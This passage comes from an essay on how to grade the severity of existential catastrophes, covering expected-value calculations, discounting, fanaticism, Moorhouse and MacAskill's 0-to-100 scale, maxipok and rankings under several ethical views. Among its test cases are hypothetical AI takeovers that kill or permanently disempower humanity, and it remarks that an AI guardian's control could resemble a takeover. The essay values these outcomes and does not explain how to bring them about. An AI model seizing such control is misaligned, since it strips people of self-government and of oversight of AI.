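| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(The paper's text gives 160v for two centuries and 0.1 per cent, but the formula gives 16v.) If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before the danger ends, so the safety of later centuries hardly matters.

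Even the bottom row falls far short of Bostrom's numbers. If people eliminated every risk they create, Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in 10,000 per century, would still limit the expected future to 10,000 centuries, which is Newberry's figure of a million years. The larger totals also require protection from natural disasters.

An AI guardian would have to remain reliable for all that time, through changes nobody can foresee. Its control might also be hard to tell apart from a takeover. A system that can prevent any catastrophe for millions of years could also enforce the comfortable powerlessness of case 5 or the dictatorship of case 6. Such a future would be long, but each century might be worth much less than v. Anyone who relies on AI to end the danger therefore has to show that the resulting world would be good as well as safe.

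However, even if the reply is probably wrong, it can greatly raise the expected value of the future. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger ends after two centuries and risk then falls to one in 10 million a century, and that otherwise risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever. The expected value of the future is then about 64,000v, compared with 4v if lasting safety is impossible. Even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety would raise it from 4v to about 10v. Thorstad shows that the arguments for a time of perils are weak, but to keep the expected value small he would have to show that the idea is almost certainly false.

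*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, makes a similar point about disputed estimates. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which fellow economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a rate ten times lower. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year, much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's.

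### Should later lives count for less?

Economists usually discount future benefits by a few per cent a year. This makes sense for money, because people can invest it and may be richer later. It is much harder to defend discounting wellbeing just because it comes later. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, even though each person who died then would lose just as much.

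A discount rate of this kind would change the ranking of outcomes. At 1 per cent a year, the whole future is worth about as much as one century at today's population, or 10 billion lives. If R is 0.9 and the survivors could rebuild at once, Parfit's two gaps would be nearly equal. If rebuilding took a thousand years, the future they regained would count for almost nothing, and the gap between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people would be by far the larger of the two.

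Uncertainty is a better reason to discount. We should give less weight to a benefit in the year 3000 if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. Thorstad observes that people who want to limit the influence of the far future may need no other reason, because a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century already reduces the weight of later years by about 0.2 per cent a year. An assessor who has included r in the estimate of F shouldn't apply a second discount for extinction. If the risk might fall, the discount for uncertainty should fall over time, because a humanity that has survived 10,000 years has probably found a way to stay safe.

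### Can anyone predict effects so far ahead?

Our influence on the future may also fade while humanity survives. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One funds a health programme that is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other funds a long-term project that slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. But in every later year, some event may wipe out the difference the project made. Thorstad treats that event as extinction, though in principle it could be anything that makes the world turn out the same with or without the project.

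The long-term project has the higher expected value if the chance of such an event is below about 0.0135 per cent a year, or 1.3 per cent a century. At that rate, the project's effect has only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 100,000 years, but the number of settled stars grows quickly enough to make up for this. Thorstad thinks settlers would more plausibly spend about a thousand years developing each planet before moving on. In that case, the threshold falls to 0.145 per cent a century. A conclusion about the far future can therefore depend heavily on a guess about how fast settlers would spread.

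The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of a treaty, a school curriculum or an AI company's rules, any of which could lose all its influence within decades. If humans died out, they would still be absent in a million years, and predicting this doesn't require tracing a long chain of later decisions. The loss would last unless another species or civilisation took our place.

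Thorstad also suggests that if earlier calculations left out three factors that could change their results a thousandfold or more, they may well have left out others. Some of those could make the future more valuable, so the possible omissions are a reason to trust any single estimate less, but not in themselves a reason to lower it.

### When tiny probabilities take over

Large enough numbers can make almost any probability, however small, seem important. Bostrom says that even if his estimate of 10⁵⁴ years of life for digital minds has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his own numbers imply about 10³⁰.

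Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or fund a project with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing a future of 10⁴⁵ lives. The project's expected value is 10¹⁵ lives, far more than a million. If the chance is 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the expected value is only 100,000 lives. The government could not find evidence to show which probability is right, yet whether it should save the million people depends on the answer. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of enormous value outweigh everything else. Greaves and MacAskill say that most of their assumptions could change without harming their case, but that the one about very small probabilities may be essential.

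One remedy is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. But a safety measure might involve 10 million engineers, each with a one-in-10-billion chance of preventing a disaster. If they all ignored that chance, the world would lose a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it. Another remedy is to cap the value any future can have. Near that cap, saving another billion people would count for almost nothing, which seems wrong to most people who care about those lives at all.

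Longtermists can also deny that the relevant probabilities are tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. His argument is reasonable for the most cautious scenario, in which humanity stays on Earth with 10 billion lives a century. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years would then give an expected 10¹⁴ lives. The argument gives much less support to the totals that depend on a galaxy full of digital minds, and it doesn't show how much any particular project would improve humanity's chances.

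A severity grade leaves out the probability of the catastrophe, but F still includes the probabilities of the futures that might have happened without it. Assessors should therefore calculate F separately for a future on Earth, for settled space and for digital minds, and publish the probability they give each one. Readers can then see when an outcome ranks higher only because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the galaxy, and decide whether to accept that ranking.

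## Expressing each outcome as a share of that future

Grading outcomes as shares of a future lets assessors compare a collapse with a dictatorship without first settling on how much is at stake in total. They may never agree on whether extinction would prevent 10¹⁴ future lives or 10⁴⁵, but they might still agree that a particular dictatorship would destroy about half of whatever was at stake.

### A gamble that fixes the value

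Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought, set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. By extinction they mean that all humans die and nothing of moral value replaces them. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. To place any other future between the two, they compare it with a gamble:

value of a future = p, if having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction

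Suppose someone thinks a mild but permanent dictatorship is as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best future. For that person, the dictatorship is worth 0.3, or 30 points if we multiply the scale by 100.

The method also allows scores below zero. A dystopia scores −20 if extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-six chance of the best future and a five-in-six chance of that dystopia.

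Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" above 50 points and "near-best", or a eutopia, above 90. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 45 to 55 points is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. The gamble is only a way to measure value, and someone can use it while still believing that it would be wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

The top mark has to stay fixed. If it moved with our own expectations, a policy that improved every possible future would also raise it, and the scores might not change. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore define the top mark by the probabilities that a much better-informed observer would assign. Nobody has those probabilities, so an assessor has to guess where the top is.

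### Five cases on the scale

The table assumes that if humanity survives, its future will be worth 10 points on average. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill says a figure below 10 is close to his own view. The ranges are only illustrative, because he and Moorhouse don't score disempowerment or any particular dictatorship. The ranges cover the value of the future and leave out direct losses, such as the 7.9 billion deaths in case 3.

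| Case | Points | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Collapse that kills 99 per cent | 5 to 9.9 | The chance of recovery is 0.5 to 0.99, and a recovered civilisation does as well as ours would have |
| 4. Takeover that kills everyone | 0 to 5 | At worst nobody conscious exists afterwards; at best the AI systems' future is half as good as ours would have been |
| 5. Comfortable takeover | Just above 0 to 8 | At worst the AI systems do nothing of value outside the Solar System; at best they do almost as well as humans would have |
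| 6. Permanent world dictatorship | −20 to 5 | Its future is worth between −2 and 0.5 times the one we could expect |
| 7. Free and rich, but a tenth of what was possible | 10 | True by definition, if "possible" means the best feasible future |

The ranges for cases 4 and 5 overlap because both depend mostly on what the AI systems do with the rest of the universe. Case 5 has the higher maximum because AI systems that keep humans comfortable are more likely to care about other minds too. If the successors in case 4 suffered, its score would be negative.

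### Measuring the loss from the best future or the expected one

To turn a score into a loss, an assessor must choose a baseline to subtract it from. The baseline could be the best feasible future, which scores 100 points, or the future humanity could expect if it survived, which scores 10 points and corresponds to F in the earlier formulas.

| Case | Loss from the best future | Loss from the expected future | Share of the expected future lost |
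|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.1 to 95 | 0.1 to 5 | 1% to 50% |
| 4 | 95 to 100 | 5 to 10 | 50% to 100% |
| 5 | 92 to just under 100 | 2 to just under 10 | 20% to almost 100% |
| 6 | 95 to 120 | 5 to 30 | 50% to 300% |
| 7 | 90 | 0 | None |

When losses are measured from the best future, almost all outcomes look alike, because every loss includes the 90 points by which humanity would on average have fallen short anyway. Extinction itself takes away 10 points, which is all that humanity could have expected to get.

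The choice of baseline matters most when comparing extinction with disempowerment. Suppose the best future scores 100, the expected future 10, the comfortable takeover 5 and extinction 0. Measured from the best future, extinction loses 100 points and the takeover loses 95, so disempowerment is 95 per cent as bad as extinction. Measured from the expected future, the losses are 10 and 5, so it is half as bad. Two people who agree on every fact and value could therefore disagree about whether disempowerment is "nearly as bad as extinction" only because they used different baselines.

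They could even disagree about whether it is a loss at all. If the AI systems turned out to have excellent values and case 5 scored 12, humanity would be 88 points short of the best future but 2 points ahead of what it could expect. (The wrong of ruling people without their consent would remain, and the scale doesn't measure it.)

The same choice explains why case 7 is so hard to classify. It is 90 points short of the best future, which sounds like a catastrophe, but on MacAskill's numbers it is about what we should expect if all goes fairly well. If we could instead expect 40 points, the same future would be a loss of 30, or three-quarters of the expected value. That would pass Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe at her lower threshold of a half, provided that some event caused the drop, such as a treaty that permanently gave each star system to whoever reached it first.

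The expected future is a better baseline than the best future for grading an event, because an event can only take away what would otherwise have existed. But a scale that used only this baseline would show no loss in case 7, so it should also include the distance from the best future, labelled as a missed opportunity.

### A narrow target

To defend low estimates for a future in which humanity survives, such as ten points, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have replaced war with bargaining and restored the natural world, and animals and digital minds suffer little. Many people would probably score this world well above 50.

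Even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way could score close to zero. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, it would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the maximum, since Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. Using all of them wouldn't guarantee a high score either, because the best uses of matter and energy may be far better than most good ones.

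People could also make a serious moral mistake without noticing, and often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. If people own digital minds, they may wrong most of the minds in existence, but if they give those minds the vote, the minds may soon outnumber humans and decide everything. Anyone who thinks that specifically human values matter would consider that a disaster. Blissful machines with no friends and no knowledge would be ideal if only pleasant experience counts, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge count too. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, while others would see the barren planets as a waste.

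Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the present world already looks like a moral catastrophe from many moral viewpoints. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year. People who care about animals see tens of billions of miserable lives on farms, and cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. If any of these groups is right, a society can contain an enormous wrong that most of its members accept.

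### Value as a product

One way to model this fragility is to multiply. Suppose that a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.021

The scores average 0.78, but their product is about 2 per cent of the maximum. Raising the five high scores to 1 would increase the product to only 3 per cent, while raising the low score to 0.9 would increase it to 64 per cent.

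They also imagine five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is 1/32, or about 0.03. They put the best feasible future at about 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile, but their definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. Measured against 0.64, the average future scores about 5 points out of 100, and only about one future in 160 is mostly great.

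These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A wise and patient society would probably do well on most of them, and a cruel one badly. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would score about 17 points and roughly one in eight would be mostly great. The results also depend on the number of factors, which nobody knows. The model shows how a low average could come about, but it isn't evidence for any particular figure.

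A narrow target can still be easy to hit. Almost no arrangements of metal and plastic are working cars, but carmakers reliably build them because they are trying to. When Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the target's width, they assume that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. MacAskill doubts that future people will find the target, but this is a further claim about what they will believe and want.

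### Could value level off?

Someone who finds these scores absurdly low might argue that value levels off, so that further galaxies add little after the first hundred billion happy people. On that view, common-sense utopia might score 80.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this view is surprisingly hard to state in a form that works. If the value of the whole universe levels off, we have to include any aliens. Humanity would then add only a tiny amount to a huge total, and over such a short stretch the value curve is almost straight. Each galaxy we settled would therefore add nearly as much value as the one before, which brings back the low score for common-sense utopia.

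If only humanity's own contribution levels off, the result depends on how suffering is counted. If good and bad things are added up separately and each total levels off, humanity could spread across the roughly 10²² star systems within reach and still miss a mostly great future because one system's worth of resources went towards misery. If the bad is subtracted from the good first, a million galaxies of misery could cancel out a million galaxies of happiness. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then raise the total from the value of extinction to that of a mostly great future.

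These difficulties are a problem for anyone who wants a tidy formula, but they are a weaker reason to abandon the judgement that common-sense utopia would be very good. People are often more confident in a judgement like that than in any formula that might explain it.

### Surviving times flourishing

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if it does avoid one. The two can simply be multiplied because a future after such a catastrophe counts as having roughly zero value.

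| Situation | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 80% | 10 | 8 | |
| Nobody faces any existential risk | 100% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| The future after survival is slightly better | 80% | 12.5 | 10 | 2 |
| The future after survival is the best feasible | 80% | 100 | 80 | 72 |

Removing all existential risk therefore adds 2 points, and so does raising the value of survival from 10 to 12.5. Fully solving the problem of poor futures would add 72 points, 36 times as much as removing all existential risk. This ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, gives a ratio of 1.9 if survival is 65 per cent likely and worth 50 points, and 9,801 if it is 99 per cent likely and worth 1 point.

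These ratios describe how much the future could improve, not how much anyone knows how to improve it. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that improving good futures may be harder than preventing disasters.

Multiplying severity by the chance that humanity avoids other existential catastrophes corrects the scale. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of some other existential catastrophe this century, an extinction event destroys an expected 8 points rather than 10.

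An assessor also has to decide which test cases count as surviving. MacAskill includes permanent disempowerment among the catastrophes a future must avoid to count as survival. But under the supplement's formal definition, a future fails to survive only if its value is within 0.1 points of zero, partly because a future run by misaligned AI systems is unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. By that rule, a comfortable takeover that scores 5 counts as survival and lowers the average for flourishing. An assessor can use either definition, but using both would count the same loss twice.

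The risk of catastrophe and the value of the future may also be connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 points, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 point. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average future is worth 10 points. But if we learn that someone has just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run, so the future they saved is worth only about 1.9 points on average. Forethought uses this example to argue that preventing extinction is less valuable than it looks. The same reasoning makes extinction less severe, since the worlds most likely to suffer it would have had worse futures anyway. The connection could also run the other way. If computers can do far more with each calculation than we realise, both a sudden AI takeover and a magnificent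 future become more likely.

### Maxipok and the outcomes in between

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one with no existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows it works on survival and ignores flourishing. Bostrom recognised this limitation, writing that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

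Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that they probably do vary continuously, and uses an example to show why this matters. Small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural variety, and so make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasts. If the future is otherwise worth 10 points,

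change in value = (0.01 × 10) + (1 × −0.5) = −0.4

The first bracket is the gain from a higher chance of survival, and the second is the loss of quality in a world now certain to survive. Under maxipok, governments should accept the deal because only the first bracket counts, even though accepting it would make the future worse.

Some people defend the sharp division by arguing that any decent civilisation would keep improving until it was nearly ideal. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments. Others argue that there is a limit to how good a future can be, so almost any surviving civilisation comes close to it. Even if that's right, there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures with negative value could then differ enormously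 in how bad they are.

A more interesting defence is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than most others, in which case any civilisation that missed it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this, but replies that groups with different values may divide space between them. If the groups that used their resources best held 30 per cent of the galaxies, the future would score around 30.

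Maxipok could also make sense if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. But if even world dictatorships eventually faded, the goal should be to keep some civilisation going, whoever runs it. People worried about the long term would then have little reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI systems could continue a civilisation of their own.

Maxipok may still be a useful rule of thumb, since one bad result in an invented example doesn't show that another rule would do better in practice. Rival governments can also agree not to destroy the world far more easily than they can agree on which values to preserve. But maxipok is much worse as a severity scale. If the line between catastrophe and "OK" were at 10 points, futures worth 9 and 11 would get opposite grades, while futures worth 11 and 90 would get the same one.

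### Where the numbers mislead

The multiplication model can't represent a future worse than extinction if every factor lies between 0 and 1. But if factors can be negative, two bad scores can multiply to a good one. A society that scores −0.5 for its treatment of humans and −0.5 for its treatment of digital minds would get +0.25, the score of a fairly good future. This is another reason to score suffering separately and subtract it. Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, says that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of the series to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely.

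Some moral views don't produce scores. The gamble method requires a person to be able to rank any two prospects, and to find the gamble and the guaranteed future equally good at some probability. Someone might think that neither a devout, traditional future nor a free, secular one is better, but that they aren't equally good either. Someone else might refuse any risk of extinction, however small, in exchange for improving a future that is already good. Neither person is irrational, but they can't use the scale. Others think one future can be better than another only from someone's particular point of view.

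Averaging the scores of different moral views is also risky. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 points on one of them and 80 on the other two, so giving each view a third of the weight produces an average of about 53 (they say 54). This treats the step from extinction to the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, which is arbitrary and has odd results. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On this method, that discovery should have reduced the influence of the view on which size matters most to less than a billionth of what it was.

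A score near zero can give the wrong impression of what a future would be like. In the same discussion, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow. Our own world with all its pain and injustice removed might score no higher, and the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be just as real. Case 5 could score close to zero even though billions of people in it live better than almost anyone does now. A scale should therefore plainly describe people's lives beside each score and compare them with life today.

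## Checking the ranking under different ethical views

A scale that runs from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1 counts good lives that never begin as part of the loss. Many people reject this. Some think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and others think some things matter besides how well lives go. An assessor can grade the same cases under several ethical views to see how much of the ranking stays the same.

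The seven cases leave some details open, so the table below makes five assumptions:

- In case 3, the survivors have a 90 per cent chance of recovery.
- In case 4, the AI systems that replace humanity feel nothing and create nobody who does.
- In case 5, the AI systems keep humans comfortable in the Solar System and do nothing of value elsewhere.
- In case 6, the dictatorship runs large prison camps. Its future is worth a fifth of a free one if happiness and suffering count equally, and less than nothing if suffering counts three times as much.
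- Humanity could otherwise expect 40 points out of 100, four times what it gets in case 7.

The numbers are ranks, with 1 for the most severe outcome.

| Ethical view | 1. Cyber-attack | 2. Pandemic | 3. Collapse | 4. Extinction | 5. Comfortable takeover | 6. Dictator-ship | 7. A tenth of the potential | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Most of the value is in future lives |
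| Person-affecting: only people now alive count | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | Deaths and hardship count, but missing generations don't |
| Suffering-focused: suffering counts three times | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Misery in the camps outweighs the good in the regime |
| Humanity as a shared project | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | What people have built and passed on matters in itself |
| Self-government as a right | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Comfort can't make up for permanent subjection |

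Extinction ranks above collapse, collapse above the pandemic, and the pandemic above the cyberattack under all five views. Dictatorship never ranks below third. The comfortable takeover's rank varies the most, from second to sixth, and the ranks of cases 3 and 7 each vary by three places. Each row shows only one version of its view, and other versions can change the order.

### The total view

Case 5, the comfortable takeover, ranks second on the total view because nearly all the wellbeing at stake is outside the Solar System. If humanity would never have left Earth, the takeover would reduce total wellbeing very little, and case 5 would drop to the bottom of the list. Case 7 would also drop to the bottom if humanity could have expected no more than 10 points.

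The gap between cases 2 and 3 depends on the size of later populations. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, accept the total view but question the assumption that the population always returns to its old path after a catastrophe short of extinction. Suppose that civilisation recovers from the pandemic in case 2, but every later generation is a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. The pandemic then removes a tenth of the future's value, which equals the expected loss from the collapse in case 3 when the chance of recovery is 90 per cent.

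### If only people alive now count

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On person-affecting views, failing to create someone harms nobody, because no one exists to suffer the loss. The simplest of these views counts only people who are already alive.

Even on this version, extinction is a disaster. If each of the 8 billion people alive today would otherwise have lived another 40 years, case 4 takes away 320 billion years of life. Lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 8 million lives. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13 million per prevented death, that is worth about $104 trillion, close to what the world economy produces in a year. So people who care nothing for future generations still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, if they think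 the risk is real and can be reduced.

They should be nearly as worried about case 3, which kills 7.9 billion people and leaves the rest in a ruined world. Case 5 drops to sixth if people are harmed only by what they can feel, but it could rank above the pandemic if losing their say over the future also harms them.

On this view, dictatorship is worse than extinction if it makes life worse than death for everyone now alive. If it only makes their lives half as good, they lose the equivalent of 160 billion good years, which is half of what they would lose in extinction.

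### When future misery counts but future happiness doesn't

Many people with person-affecting sympathies accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a life not worth living makes the world worse, while creating one worth living makes it neither better nor worse. On this view, future prisoners whose lives aren't worth living count against a dictatorship. If 10 billion people live under the regime each century and 1 per cent of them have such lives, the regime produces 8 billion of these lives in 8,000 years, which equals the number of deaths in case 4.

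By the same reasoning, extinction might seem better than almost any future. Even a free and happy world would contain some miserable lives, and the happy ones wouldn't count in its favour. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that this doesn't follow. His argument compares three small worlds, where a negative number means a life not worth living:

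| World | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B only adds lives worth living to A, so under the asymmetry B isn't worse than A. C is plausibly better than B, because Carl gains more than Ben loses. If C were worse than A, B would be worse than A too, which contradicts the first step. So C isn't worse than A, even though it contains a life not worth living. This means that good lives can cancel out the badness of bad ones, although they add no value by themselves.

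They can also cancel out good things. Suppose Ann's wellbeing rises from 5 to 6 and Ben comes into existence at 1. A world with both at 5 would be better than this one, because it is more equal and has a higher total, yet it would be no better than a world with Ann alone at 5. So the change hasn't made the world better overall, even though Ann gained. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may have to say that a free future is neither better nor worse than an empty one, and may have to say the same of a dictatorship in which most lives are worth living. They can still condemn case 4 because 8 billion people are killed.

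The asymmetry also affects the grade for case 3. Ord suggests that even people who see no value in creating future generations would want to avoid the collapse of civilisation. Aird, in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, replies that people who accept the asymmetry might not mind a lasting collapse if lives after it were still worth living. They would object to the 7.9 billion deaths, but the survivors' chance of recovery would hardly affect how they graded the case.

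### If suffering counts for more

*Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that *What We Owe the Future* never addresses whether any amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. Giving suffering three times the weight of happiness is enough to move case 6 from third place to first. The other cases stay in the same order, as long as free futures contain more than three units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

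Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain, and happiness can't make up for any of it. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would favour using a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, since everyone who lives on will suffer at some point. On this view, extinction could fall from second place to last, below even the cyberattack, because suffering would continue after a cyberattack.

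Mogensen notes that Smart's argument overlooks the animals that human extinction would leave behind. Whether extinction reduced overall suffering would depend on what happened to them and, in case 4, also on whether the AI systems really feel nothing. According to Mogensen, few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously, but many accept views that give suffering some extra weight. An assessor should probably test the ranking by giving suffering some extra weight, and report separately that strict negative utilitarianism reverses the top of the ranking.

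### Humanity as a shared project

Some reasons to want humanity to continue have little to do with the number of happy lives. The philosopher Robert Adams saw humanity's future as a vast project shared across generations. Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He thought that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then lose its point. If he is right, expecting extinction harms people long before it happens.

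*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) considers the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain it. This would explain why people want humanity to last but don't want it to be as large as possible at any given time. Case 7 ranks only sixth on this view because humanity still exists and is free, even though it never fills the galaxies.

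Collapse rises to second place if we accept a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. G. A. Cohen, whose work Mogensen discusses, defended this bias. Case 3 would destroy thousands of languages, crafts and traditions along with the people who practise them. Those of a later civilisation might be equally good, but they would be different.

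The comfortable takeover is harder to rank. People would still sing, marry and teach their children, so much of what they inherited would survive, but they could no longer direct the project. Someone who mainly values human striving and achievement might rank case 5 higher, and Mogensen describes an old fear that comfort and security will leave people with nothing great to strive for.

He also doubts that this kind of view gives much support to human survival. Cohen wanted to preserve only what is valuable on the whole, and excluded unjust social arrangements. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humanity ended. Anyone who wants to conserve existing species also has to consider how many of them humans are wiping out. These doubts are strongest in case 6, where a defender of the view can't simply say that at least humanity survived.

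### Self-government as a right

On this view, people have a right to govern themselves, and no amount of welfare justifies taking it away. The table uses a strict version, in which an assessor first asks whether humanity has permanently lost self-government. That happens in cases 4, 5 and 6, so they rank as the three worst. Among them, the case where everyone is killed is the worst, and the one where everyone is kept comfortable is the least bad.

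The strict version ranks the comfortable takeover as worse than a collapse that kills 7.9 billion people, because the survivors of the collapse will probably govern themselves again. Many defenders of rights would object that the dead have lost their say too. On a milder version, saving lives can make up for subjection but comfort can't, so cases 3 and 5 change places.

An assessor could also count rights violations. A permanent takeover would then eventually become worse than extinction, because it wrongs every new generation. But by that measure, killing everyone would protect people's rights, which can't be what defenders of self-government have in mind.

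### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. The study used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was greater. The study counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the gap between 80 and 100 per cent.

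The experiments included 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Different participants read different versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
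|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors recover and reach a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. More people found extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, which draw attention away from human deaths, although the effect of sterility in the American sample could have been due to chance.

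The last row is harder to interpret because that version changes several things at once. Participants read that the survivors recover, which the basic version leaves open. Someone who thinks the chance of recovery is 50% or less should choose the first gap even on the total view, so some participants may have changed their answer because the facts changed. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which might move someone who cares about humanity's inheritance but not about the number of future lives.

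In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, people thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. Their reasons come from several of the views in the ranking table, so a scale based on only one view would leave out things that many people care about.

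When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, it put reducing this risk sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Neither team asked people to compare extinction with a lasting dystopia or a comfortable takeover, so their results can't show whether the public would accept the order of cases 4, 5 and 6, where the ethical views differ most.

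### Grading without settling the ethics

The simplest way to deal with moral uncertainty is to publish several rankings and let readers see where they differ. A regulator that needs a single list can average the ranks, giving each view a weight. With equal weights, the averages in the table are 1.2 for extinction, 2.4 for dictatorship, 3.6 for both the collapse and the comfortable takeover, 5.2 for the pandemic, 5.6 for case 7 and 6.4 for the cyberattack.

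Averaging ranks throws away how far apart the outcomes are. Second place might be almost as bad as first or a thousand times less bad. Mogensen describes an alternative that many philosophers favour, which is to weight the values themselves by how confident one is in each view. In terms of losses,

expected loss = c₁ × L₁ + c₂ × L₂ + …

where c₁ is the assessor's confidence in the first view, L₁ is the loss according to that view, and so on.

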